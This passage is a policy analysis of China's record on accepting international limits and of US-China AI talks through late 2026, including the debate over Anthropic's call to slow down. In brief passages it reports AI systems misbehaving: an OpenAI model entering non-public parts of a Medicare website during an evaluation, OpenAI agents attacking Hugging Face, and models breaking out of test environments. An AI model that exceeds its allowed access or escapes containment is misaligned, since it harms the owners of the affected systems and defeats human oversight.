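Most of these limits did little to slow China's growth. Limits on carbon emissions threatened it more, which makes climate the closest parallel to AI. In 2009 China was burning nearly half the world's coal, and its diplomats went to the Copenhagen climate conference determined to avoid a cap on its emissions. They argued that rich countries had caused the problem and had no right to stop poorer ones from developing.

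China offered to reduce carbon intensity, the emissions for each unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. Such a target limits emissions only if growth is slow. An economy that grows by 8 percent a year for 15 years becomes 3.2 times as large, so even if intensity falls by 45 percent, total emissions rise by about three-quarters. China also resisted foreign checks on its figures and settled for "consultations" that would respect its sovereignty.

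In a joint announcement with Barack Obama in November 2014, Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. The unequal terms made the deal easier for China to accept, since its emissions could keep growing for another decade and a half. In 2020 Xi moved the peak to before 2030 and added a goal of carbon neutrality by 2060. In September 2025 he announced China's first target for an absolute reduction, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035.

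Beijing had its own reasons to change. Smog over northern cities had become a political problem by 2013. Solar panels became far cheaper, and Chinese companies came to make more than 80 percent of them, so other countries' climate policies created jobs in China. Beijing announced its 2025 target eight months after Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement for the second time, which suggests that China was not cutting emissions only in exchange for American cuts.

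China has a fairly good record of keeping its climate promises, partly because it promises cautiously. It beat its 2020 carbon-intensity target and reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity six years early. By the end of 2024, though, it was well behind on a further intensity cut due in 2025. Its new emissions target is weak, and because it counts from a peak that Beijing has not specified, higher emissions in the next few years would make it easier to meet. China took 16 years to go from refusing a cap on emissions to accepting one, which is slow compared with the pace of AI, where companies have released several generations of models in the past two years.

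### Autonomous weapons

In April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners first welcomed this as support for a complete ban, but the delegation then made clear that countries could still develop and produce the weapons.

China's definition left little to ban. To be covered, a weapon had to be lethal, act without human involvement throughout its task, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things its makers had not expected. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the definition.

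The position requires China to give up almost nothing and doesn't restrict its drone industry. The United States hasn't offered more, as it has opposed a binding treaty and prefers voluntary principles. Nobody can judge China's compliance, because no treaty exists.

### Two disputed deals with Washington

In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for its own businesses. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying. Washington had charged five Chinese military officers the year before and was threatening sanctions, so Xi had good reason to sign before his state visit.

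Private security companies then saw Chinese break-ins at American companies fall steeply. One of them, FireEye, dated the start of the decline to 2014, before the agreement, and thought the American charges and a reorganisation of the Chinese military had contributed. Part of the drop may also have been a move to methods that were harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the pledge, and prosecutors charged two hackers who they said worked with the Ministry of State Security. China denies the accusations. The pledge's wording was bound to cause arguments, since a stolen jet engine design can serve both an air force and an airline. At best the pledge held for a year or two, while relations were good and the threat of sanctions was recent.

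The 2020 trade deal is easier to judge because it set numerical targets. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of about $502 billion. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, found that China bought about $289 billion, or 57 percent of that total, which was less than it would have bought at 2017 levels.

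The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, particularly in travel, and Boeing could not deliver its grounded 737 Max. Bown also thought the targets were unrealistic from the start. But China missed them by too much for these reasons to explain the whole gap. It did better on changing its rules, for instance by opening its market to more American food and financial companies. Its record on rules is a better guide to how it would treat an AI limit, because rules depend mainly on officials, while imports depend on what thousands of companies want to buy.

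Chinese officials can reply that the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and that it has left the Paris agreement twice. The United States generally withdrew openly, sometimes after accusing another party of cheating. China, by contrast, is usually accused of staying in agreements while evading them, and either practice would worry a partner in an agreement on AI.

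### What went with acceptance

Four conditions might explain when China accepts a limit: the terms are equal, the limit does little harm to growth, China already has the capability it needs, and the limit brings some benefit at home. The table applies them to the main limits that involved other countries.

| Limit | Equal terms | Low cost to growth | Capability in hand | Benefit at home | Result |
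|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | No, they favoured China | Yes | Yes | Better foreign relations | Joined, with early lapses |
| Test ban, 1996 | Same rule, but the US was ahead | Yes | Yes | Small | Signed, one alleged breach |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Trade, Japanese clean-up | Joined and inspected |
| Emissions cap, 2009 | Disputed | No | No | Cleaner air | Refused |
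| Emissions cut, 2025 | Looser than for rich countries | Yes | Yes | Clean air and exports | Accepted, too early to judge |
| Hacking pledge, 2015 | Yes | Unclear | No | Avoided sanctions | Kept briefly, if at all |
| Purchase targets, 2020 | No, only China had to buy | Yes | Not relevant | Some tariff relief | Missed |
| Cap on warheads | Not on current proposals | Yes | No | Small | Refused |

Equal terms matter less than Chinese diplomats suggest. Beijing was content with unequal terms that favoured it, and in 1996 it accepted a freeze on nuclear testing that preserved a large American lead. Low cost seems almost necessary for agreement but isn't enough, since China hasn't agreed to cap its warheads even though a cap would save money. Benefits at home helped most with climate, where they seem to have mattered more than anything Washington did.

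China's capability in a technology best distinguishes the limits it accepted from those it refused. It signed the test ban when its leaders thought their weapons were good enough, and it refuses a cap on warheads now that its leaders no longer think so. They could consider an arsenal good enough even if it didn't equal those of other powers. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany, and on that reasoning a few dozen would deter almost anyone. But eight cases are too few to prove a rule, and historians could describe several of them differently.

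AI meets this condition poorly. China trails the United States by months in models and by much more in computing power, and its leaders have no obvious point at which they could call their AI sufficient. A slightly weaker model may be adequate in a factory but lose to a stronger one in a cyberattack. The effect of a freeze on growth is also uncertain, because existing models could keep spreading through the economy for years, but Beijing is counting on better ones. At home, the benefit would be protection from accidents and from American hacking tools, which is harder to see than clean air, at least until an accident or attack happens.

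A freeze on frontier AI today therefore looks more like the cap on warheads than the test ban. Notification and narrow limits on use resemble commitments China has already accepted. A ceiling above China's present level would let it reach a capability it considered sufficient, and access to American chips could provide the domestic benefit. Xi's 2014 pledge to peak emissions was a bargain of that sort, made five years after the Copenhagen climate summit.

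## What China has agreed to in talks on AI

China has signed several broad declarations on AI since 2021 and has reached two clear understandings with the United States: that humans will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that the two governments will set up a channel for AI incidents. In November 2026 an American official reported a third understanding, on military operations, which China's accounts of the meeting don't confirm. Neither China nor the United States has agreed to a freeze or a ceiling on AI development.

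### Early declarations

In November 2021 China and the other 192 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. They agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. These limits apply to how AI is used, and foreign critics had long attacked China for social scoring and mass surveillance. But UNESCO recommendations are not binding, and Beijing, which regards its cameras and facial recognition as ordinary policing, kept using them. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it made no commitment.

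A year later China sent the United Nations a position paper on AI ethics. It urged governments to prohibit uses of AI that broke laws or ethical standards, and to work towards an international agreement. These proposals to limit the use of AI were not binding.

At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both joined a call for responsible military use of AI. The call contained principles about human responsibility but no specific limit. At the next conference, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, both countries declined to sign.

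Xi set out China's general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He called for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it, and he objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold others back. Chinese officials have repeated these points at almost every meeting since.

Two weeks later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed its declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because their makers could not control them. The signatories promised to study these risks together and to write their own policies, so the declaration does not limit AI development. It matters because Beijing formally accepted loss of control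 as a shared danger. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister of science, again insisted in his speech there on equal rights to develop AI. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

These meetings came closest to setting a limit on AI in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks would become severe without extra safeguards. Governments could later have turned a shared threshold into a rule about what companies may build. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China accepted a much vaguer declaration that the Trump administration refused to sign. Both governments endorsed another voluntary declaration in New Delhi a year later.

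### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Xi and Biden agreed to open official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no joint project. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans afterwards called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans had complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese had complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to take the lead in making rules, while Washington avoided the words "rules" and "standards" and spoke of building a consensus.

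China and the United States found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations itself, where each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI that year. The American resolution set a non-binding limit on use, calling on countries to stop using AI systems that could not comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution was about helping poorer countries to develop AI.

The nuclear statement followed in November, when Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes in Lima. China had reportedly spent months resisting any talks on nuclear arms, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Nobody disputes that both leaders made the commitment. China published it at the time, and *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University, a leading Chinese university, still says both presidents affirmed it.

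It was also an easy commitment to make, because neither country was known to want a computer to launch its missiles, and the Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for American forces the month before. The commitment still allows an AI system to analyse radar and satellite data, report that an attack is under way and recommend a response to a president who has ten minutes to decide. The president would make the decision, but would depend almost entirely on the system's analysis.

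In the same statement, the two leaders said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Unlike almost everything else the two governments have agreed to, this concerns development, but it doesn't specify anything that either would have to stop building.

### China's 2025 plan

The official talks then lapsed. Fudan University notes that the second round never got onto the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Geopolitechs describes the American government as lukewarm about resuming them. The two countries spent most of 2025 arguing about tariffs, chips and rare earths.

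In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points cover subjects from computing infrastructure and data to energy use. The points on safety include testing for risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. Some of this could lead to notification, but the plan contains no freeze or ceiling, and much of it is about helping more countries build and use AI. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

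The Trump administration had published its own plan three days earlier, with the stated aim of winning the AI race. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Beijing could therefore propose global governance with little risk that Washington would accept and hold it to the details. An organisation based in Shanghai would also increase Chinese influence. China's plan is better evidence of how Beijing wants to be seen, particularly by developing countries, than of what it would give up.

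### The May summit in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced this on 19 May. The White House had issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May, but Geopolitechs observed on 19 May that it had still not formally announced the dialogue. Trump and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed it only in television interviews.

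Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University points out that this shifted the subject from military rivalry to a threat both governments could agree on. In the same week Bessent said that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead. He also said that it would put American values into its rules for AI and spread them around the world, which Chinese officials were unlikely to welcome.

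Such a protocol would limit who may have a model, which is closer to a limit on use than on development. But it would demand more of China, whose companies often release open-weight models that anyone, including criminals, can download. Neither government has since announced agreeing to one.

The summit did not resolve the dispute over chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that a new Board of Trade seemed designed for "non-sensitive goods", excluding AI and advanced semiconductors. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls had not been a major topic. Trump first said they hadn't come up, then said they had.

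Washington had loosened the controls slightly. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in total. But Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Washington required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and demanded a share of the revenue. Chinese officials worried that somebody might tamper with the chips on the way, and they did not want their data centres to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity about AI, and many people in Beijing probably agree.

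In July the foreign ministry's Lin Jian said China was ready to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI, Beijing News reported. The dialogue began two months later.

### AI joins the trade talks

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and Greer represented the United States. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence about AI, which reports only that the teams discussed it. Four days later a commerce ministry spokesman described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

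This was a considerable change from Geneva, where diplomats and security officials led the talks. The negotiators now had authority over tariffs and a strong interest in chips, so they were better placed to exchange restraint on AI for access to computing power. But a dispute over soybeans or rare earths can now interrupt talks about safety. Trade officials are also unlikely to be the best people to discuss how a model behaves when it detects a test, and neither government has published a list of the technical experts who attended, if any did.

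### The Washington summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the White House talks on the 24th, he said that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent people from abusing the technology. He also said that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other, which was presumably aimed at the export controls. In the same account, Trump replied that AI mattered to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

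AI was the seventh of eight results China listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China and the United States agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to hold its next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Like the AI incident channel, the memorandum is a form of notification, but it isn't specifically about AI.

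The American text, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly the same. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in two places. In the White House's version, the next exchange was to happen "by" November, and the subject was "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this term. China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, but it means that an American account of what Xi agreed to already differed from the Chinese text before November.

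Neither side had obtained or offered a limit on development. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials were rejecting American calls for a slowdown in the same month, so neither country's leaders were willing to discuss one. On 28 September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

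### What the incident channel lacks

The channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks, but it is still mostly a plan. Neither government has said publicly who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments have agreed to create a way to give notice, but they haven't published any requirement to use it.

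An incident in June 2026 shows how much China and the United States still have to settle. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a website that reports statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the model had entered a Chinese health database instead, OpenAI would first have had to notice and tell the American government. An official in Washington would have had to decide that the intrusion was serious enough to report to Beijing, although it had done no known damage and reporting it would embarrass a leading American company. Someone in Beijing would then have had to answer, and believe that the model had acted without orders from American intelligence.

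The last step may be the hardest. In an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The hotline comparison is also discouraging because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

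Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. The two sides could, for example, agree on a common form for describing an incident long before they are willing to discuss the model that caused it.

### Bessent's November agenda

On 10 November Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a speech in New York about the coming summit in Shenzhen. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He repeated that the two countries would have a direct channel for serious incidents, and warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

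These were American expectations. China's summary of the September agreement mentioned only risks, benefits and incidents, and EconoTimes notes that it did not list testing or human authority among the subjects for November. Beijing may well have been willing to discuss both, since Chinese regulators already test models and Xi often speaks of human control. But if the talks produced nothing on testing, China would not have broken a promise.

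Washington tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips six days after the speech. The new Commerce Department measures include chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The H200 remained the best chip that China could buy with a licence, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few. From Beijing's perspective, the Americans were proposing to cooperate on AI safety in the same month that they further restricted Chinese AI.

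### The Shenzhen meeting and military AI

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this very important. He described the agreement in slightly different ways during the interview. He first said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

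These would be quite different rules. If a general approved an offensive and AI-controlled drones then chose and attacked 200 targets in a day without asking anyone, the last version would allow it, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version might forbid it, because the drones made 200 military decisions alone. The two governments would also have to agree on when a cyberattack becomes a major military operation.

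China's official accounts don't make clear what the leaders agreed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That is consistent with Bessent's account, but the statement is general, and neither this report nor Xinhua's longer one in Chinese mentions military decisions. According to the longer report, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". Its incomplete list of the Chinese officials present includes the foreign minister and He Lifeng but no military officer.

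Bessent may have been right. Leaders often discuss more than their governments publish, and the rule would be a small concession for both sides. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons, and a Pentagon directive already called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But Bessent also had a reason to present a general remark by Xi as a firm commitment, because he had just returned from a summit with few concrete results. The Lima statement is more solid evidence because both governments published the same commitment. More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

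It is also unclear whether the separate AI round planned for November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a session on AI, and neither government appears to have published a result from one. Officials may have met privately, or may count the leaders' conversation as the AI round. If the round didn't happen, the public record doesn't show which side was responsible. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce a new date or jointly publish the military commitment.

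### How the agreements sort

The table covers the main texts and talks, including China's own proposals.

| Date | Text or talks | China | United States | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | UNESCO recommendation | Accepted | Not a member | Limit on use, not binding |
| Nov 2022 | Position paper on AI ethics | Proposed | No part in it | Limits on use, proposed only |
| Feb 2023 | Hague call on military AI | Accepted | Accepted | None, general principles |
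| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Proposed | No part in it | None, general principles |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Accepted | Accepted | None, shared view of the risks |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Took part | Took part | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | Attended, did not sign | Accepted | None, but a possible step towards a ceiling |
| Mar and Jul 2024 | Two UN resolutions | Accepted both | Accepted both | Limit on use in the American one, not binding |
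| Nov 2024 | Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Confirmed | Confirmed | Limit on use |
| Feb 2025 | Paris declaration | Accepted | Refused | None, general principles |
| Jul 2025 | Action plan and World AI Cooperation Organisation | Proposed | No part in it | None, with some ideas for notification |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Accepted | Accepted | None, general principles |
| May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | Confirmed | Confirmed in interviews | None |
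| Sep 2026 | First session, in New York | Took part | Took part | None |
| Sep 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed | Notification, with no published duty to warn |
| Sep 2026 | Planned military crisis memorandum | Confirmed | Confirmed | Notification, not specific to AI |
| Nov 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations | Not confirmed | Reported by Bessent | Limit on use |

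Most of these texts are declarations of principle or agreements to talk. The firmer commitments between the two governments cover war and emergencies, where each side fears what the other's AI systems might do and gives up little by promising restraint. None requires companies in either country to train smaller models, delay releases or build fewer data centres.

A few of these agreements touch on AI development. The UNESCO members agreed that developers should assess the ethical effects of their systems, and the Bletchley signatories said that companies building the most powerful models had a particular responsibility to test them. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would go a little further if it happened, and might make it easier to agree on a shared threshold. But the two governments could share testing methods for years without their companies slowing down.

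The absence of a freeze or a ceiling is only limited evidence of Beijing's attitude, because neither government is publicly known to have proposed one to the other in official talks. Washington came to the 2026 talks determined to keep its lead and was tightening its chip controls as they continued. China has shown that it will accept warnings and some limits on military use when the United States accepts them too. But Washington hasn't offered a ceiling that would let China catch up, so there is no record of how Beijing would respond to one.

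## Why Beijing rejected the 2026 calls to slow down

The 2026 calls to slow AI development came from American companies rather than from Washington. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed him. Chinese state media attacked the essay, mainly because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese officials were more careful and haven't said publicly whether China would accept a limit without the chip restrictions.

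### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he took as a warning. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

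Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei wanted companies to take longer over each model so that safety work could keep up, but he didn't ask for a freeze on training or a ceiling on AI development.

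In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily Online, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*).

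From an American point of view, the chip restrictions supported the slowdown. A country seven months ahead can use a few of those months for safety tests and still be first, and restrictions that lengthened its lead would give it more time. But to the Chinese, Amodei was asking China to fall further behind so that Americans could be careful without losing their lead.

Trump didn't want the plan either. He told an audience by telephone, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress", according to the *Fortune* article *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

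### The Chinese replies

The *Global Times* replied first. Its editorial of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. When a reporter asked Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry about it the next day, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that everyone should work together. Guo was attacking the way Americans were discussing AI, and he left open what China might agree to.

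Guo was milder on 15 September, when a reporter asked about the American calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua, he said that AI's rapid development made it more important to strengthen safeguards against it getting out of control. He added that no country or company could find a solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main place to look for one.

On 9 September, the commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Xinhua. Stan describes this as a harsher reply to the essay, which the ministry supposedly called further proof of that pursuit, but the essay appeared three days later. The ministry was answering three American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It said distillation was normal practice and that American companies did it to Chinese models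 too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, but also offered constructive talks on AI between equals. So Beijing was already accusing Washington of using AI policy to hold China back when Amodei proposed doing so openly.

After Xi's visit to Washington, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador there, sounded even friendlier. Xie told *Newsweek* that China and the United States should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of racing to arm themselves, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). His examples were the AI dialogue and the new incident channel, neither of which requires anyone to build more slowly, though "brakes" could also cover a limit on development. Xie also defended open-weight models, pointing out that a Chinese one had helped to stop the Hugging Face attack.

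The argument started again on 30 November, when Amodei and Altman each published an essay saying that their companies had slowed some of their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted Washington to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". Two days later, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, spoke at the Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen said that "development is paramount". Gong objected to letting a few powerful people with vested interests set the pace. Gong thought evidence and market forces should set it, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

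Amodei then said he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", though he thought one very unlikely (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry's Mao Ning whether China would agree to slow AI on those terms. Mao said China had noted the remarks and supported discussing AI safety at the United Nations (Yicai, *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？*, 2026). She also repeated, almost word for word, Guo's September line about safeguards against loss of control, which suggests both were using an agreed text.

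That answer leaves the question open. Sending it to the United Nations, where almost 200 governments would have a say, is an easy way to avoid it. But Mao could easily have said that China would never slow down, and chose not to. Nobody had made Beijing a formal offer, and a government gains little by announcing its terms in reply to a company's chief executive.

### Chinese support for slowing down

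No leading Chinese AI company or senior official appears to have publicly backed the September calls. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic getting advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. The *Fortune* article says the Chinese public generally sees a slowdown as an American attempt to get ahead, but it cites no poll.

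Some of China's most senior AI scientists had supported strict limits earlier. In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories included Zhang Peng, head of the company now called Z.ai, and Andrew Yao, the only scientist in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed an international call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it.

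These signatures show that respected people in China can favour limits on development without ruining their careers. They are weaker evidence of support for slowing down now, because both texts concern systems more advanced than those on sale when the scientists signed. Z.ai has also kept building frontier models.

Even Gao would restrict some AI, telling the Hong Kong forum that rules should target systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Framework 3.0 already describes models that broke out of test environments. If regulators took Gao's words literally, they might therefore have to stop work on some of the most advanced models. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

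Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told the *Guardian* that he sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Amodei and Beijing describe similar dangers but disagree about who should slow down and what else the deal should include.

### Whether a slowdown would preserve the American lead

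The Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that a leader struggling to keep its lead will "want everyone else to slow down". Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, made the same point in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, saying that rules for AI should not lock in the advantages some countries already have.

Anthropic has given Beijing good grounds for suspicion. Its policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges America and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". In written Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

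Americans have questioned Amodei's motives too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed new rules for the race. In the *Global Times* report that People's Daily Online carried, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic also wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

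A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it, and China's own standards committee, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, has issued much the same warning. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. Faisal reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is a modest sacrifice for a company whose Chinese rivals are several months behind, but it counts against Ma's prediction.

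American politicians fear the opposite of what Ma fears. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI would make America lose its edge over China. Ma and Johnson could both be right, because they are thinking of different limits.

Suppose the leader's best AI scores 100 and the follower's 80, and each gains 10 points a year. A freeze keeps the gap at 20 points. Under a ceiling of 110, the leader has to stop after one year and the follower catches up after three. The table also shows three ways of slowing down without stopping.

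| Arrangement | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| Freeze | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ceiling of 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Both slow to 5 points a year | 115 | 95 | 20 |
| Only the leader slows to 5 | 115 | 110 | 5 |
| Leader slows to 8, chip controls slow the follower to 4 | 124 | 92 | 32 |

Johnson's fear fits the case where only America slows down, and the follower catches up in four years. Ma's complaint fits the last row, which is closest to what Amodei described. The speeds in the table are invented, but Amodei himself said the measures would widen the lead.

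The gap would also be 20 points without a limit, so a freeze takes away the follower's chance of catching up only if it was going to catch up. If the follower were gaining 15 points a year to the leader's 10, a freeze would stop it from drawing level in four years. But if AI research by AI doubled the leader's gains to 20 points a year while the follower's stayed at 10, the gap would grow to 50 points in three years, and a freeze would protect China from falling much further behind. Chinese models have trailed by anything from four to 14 months since 2023, which is too wide a range to show whether the gap is closing or growing. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, though, Beijing has more to gain from a freeze than its newspapers suggest.

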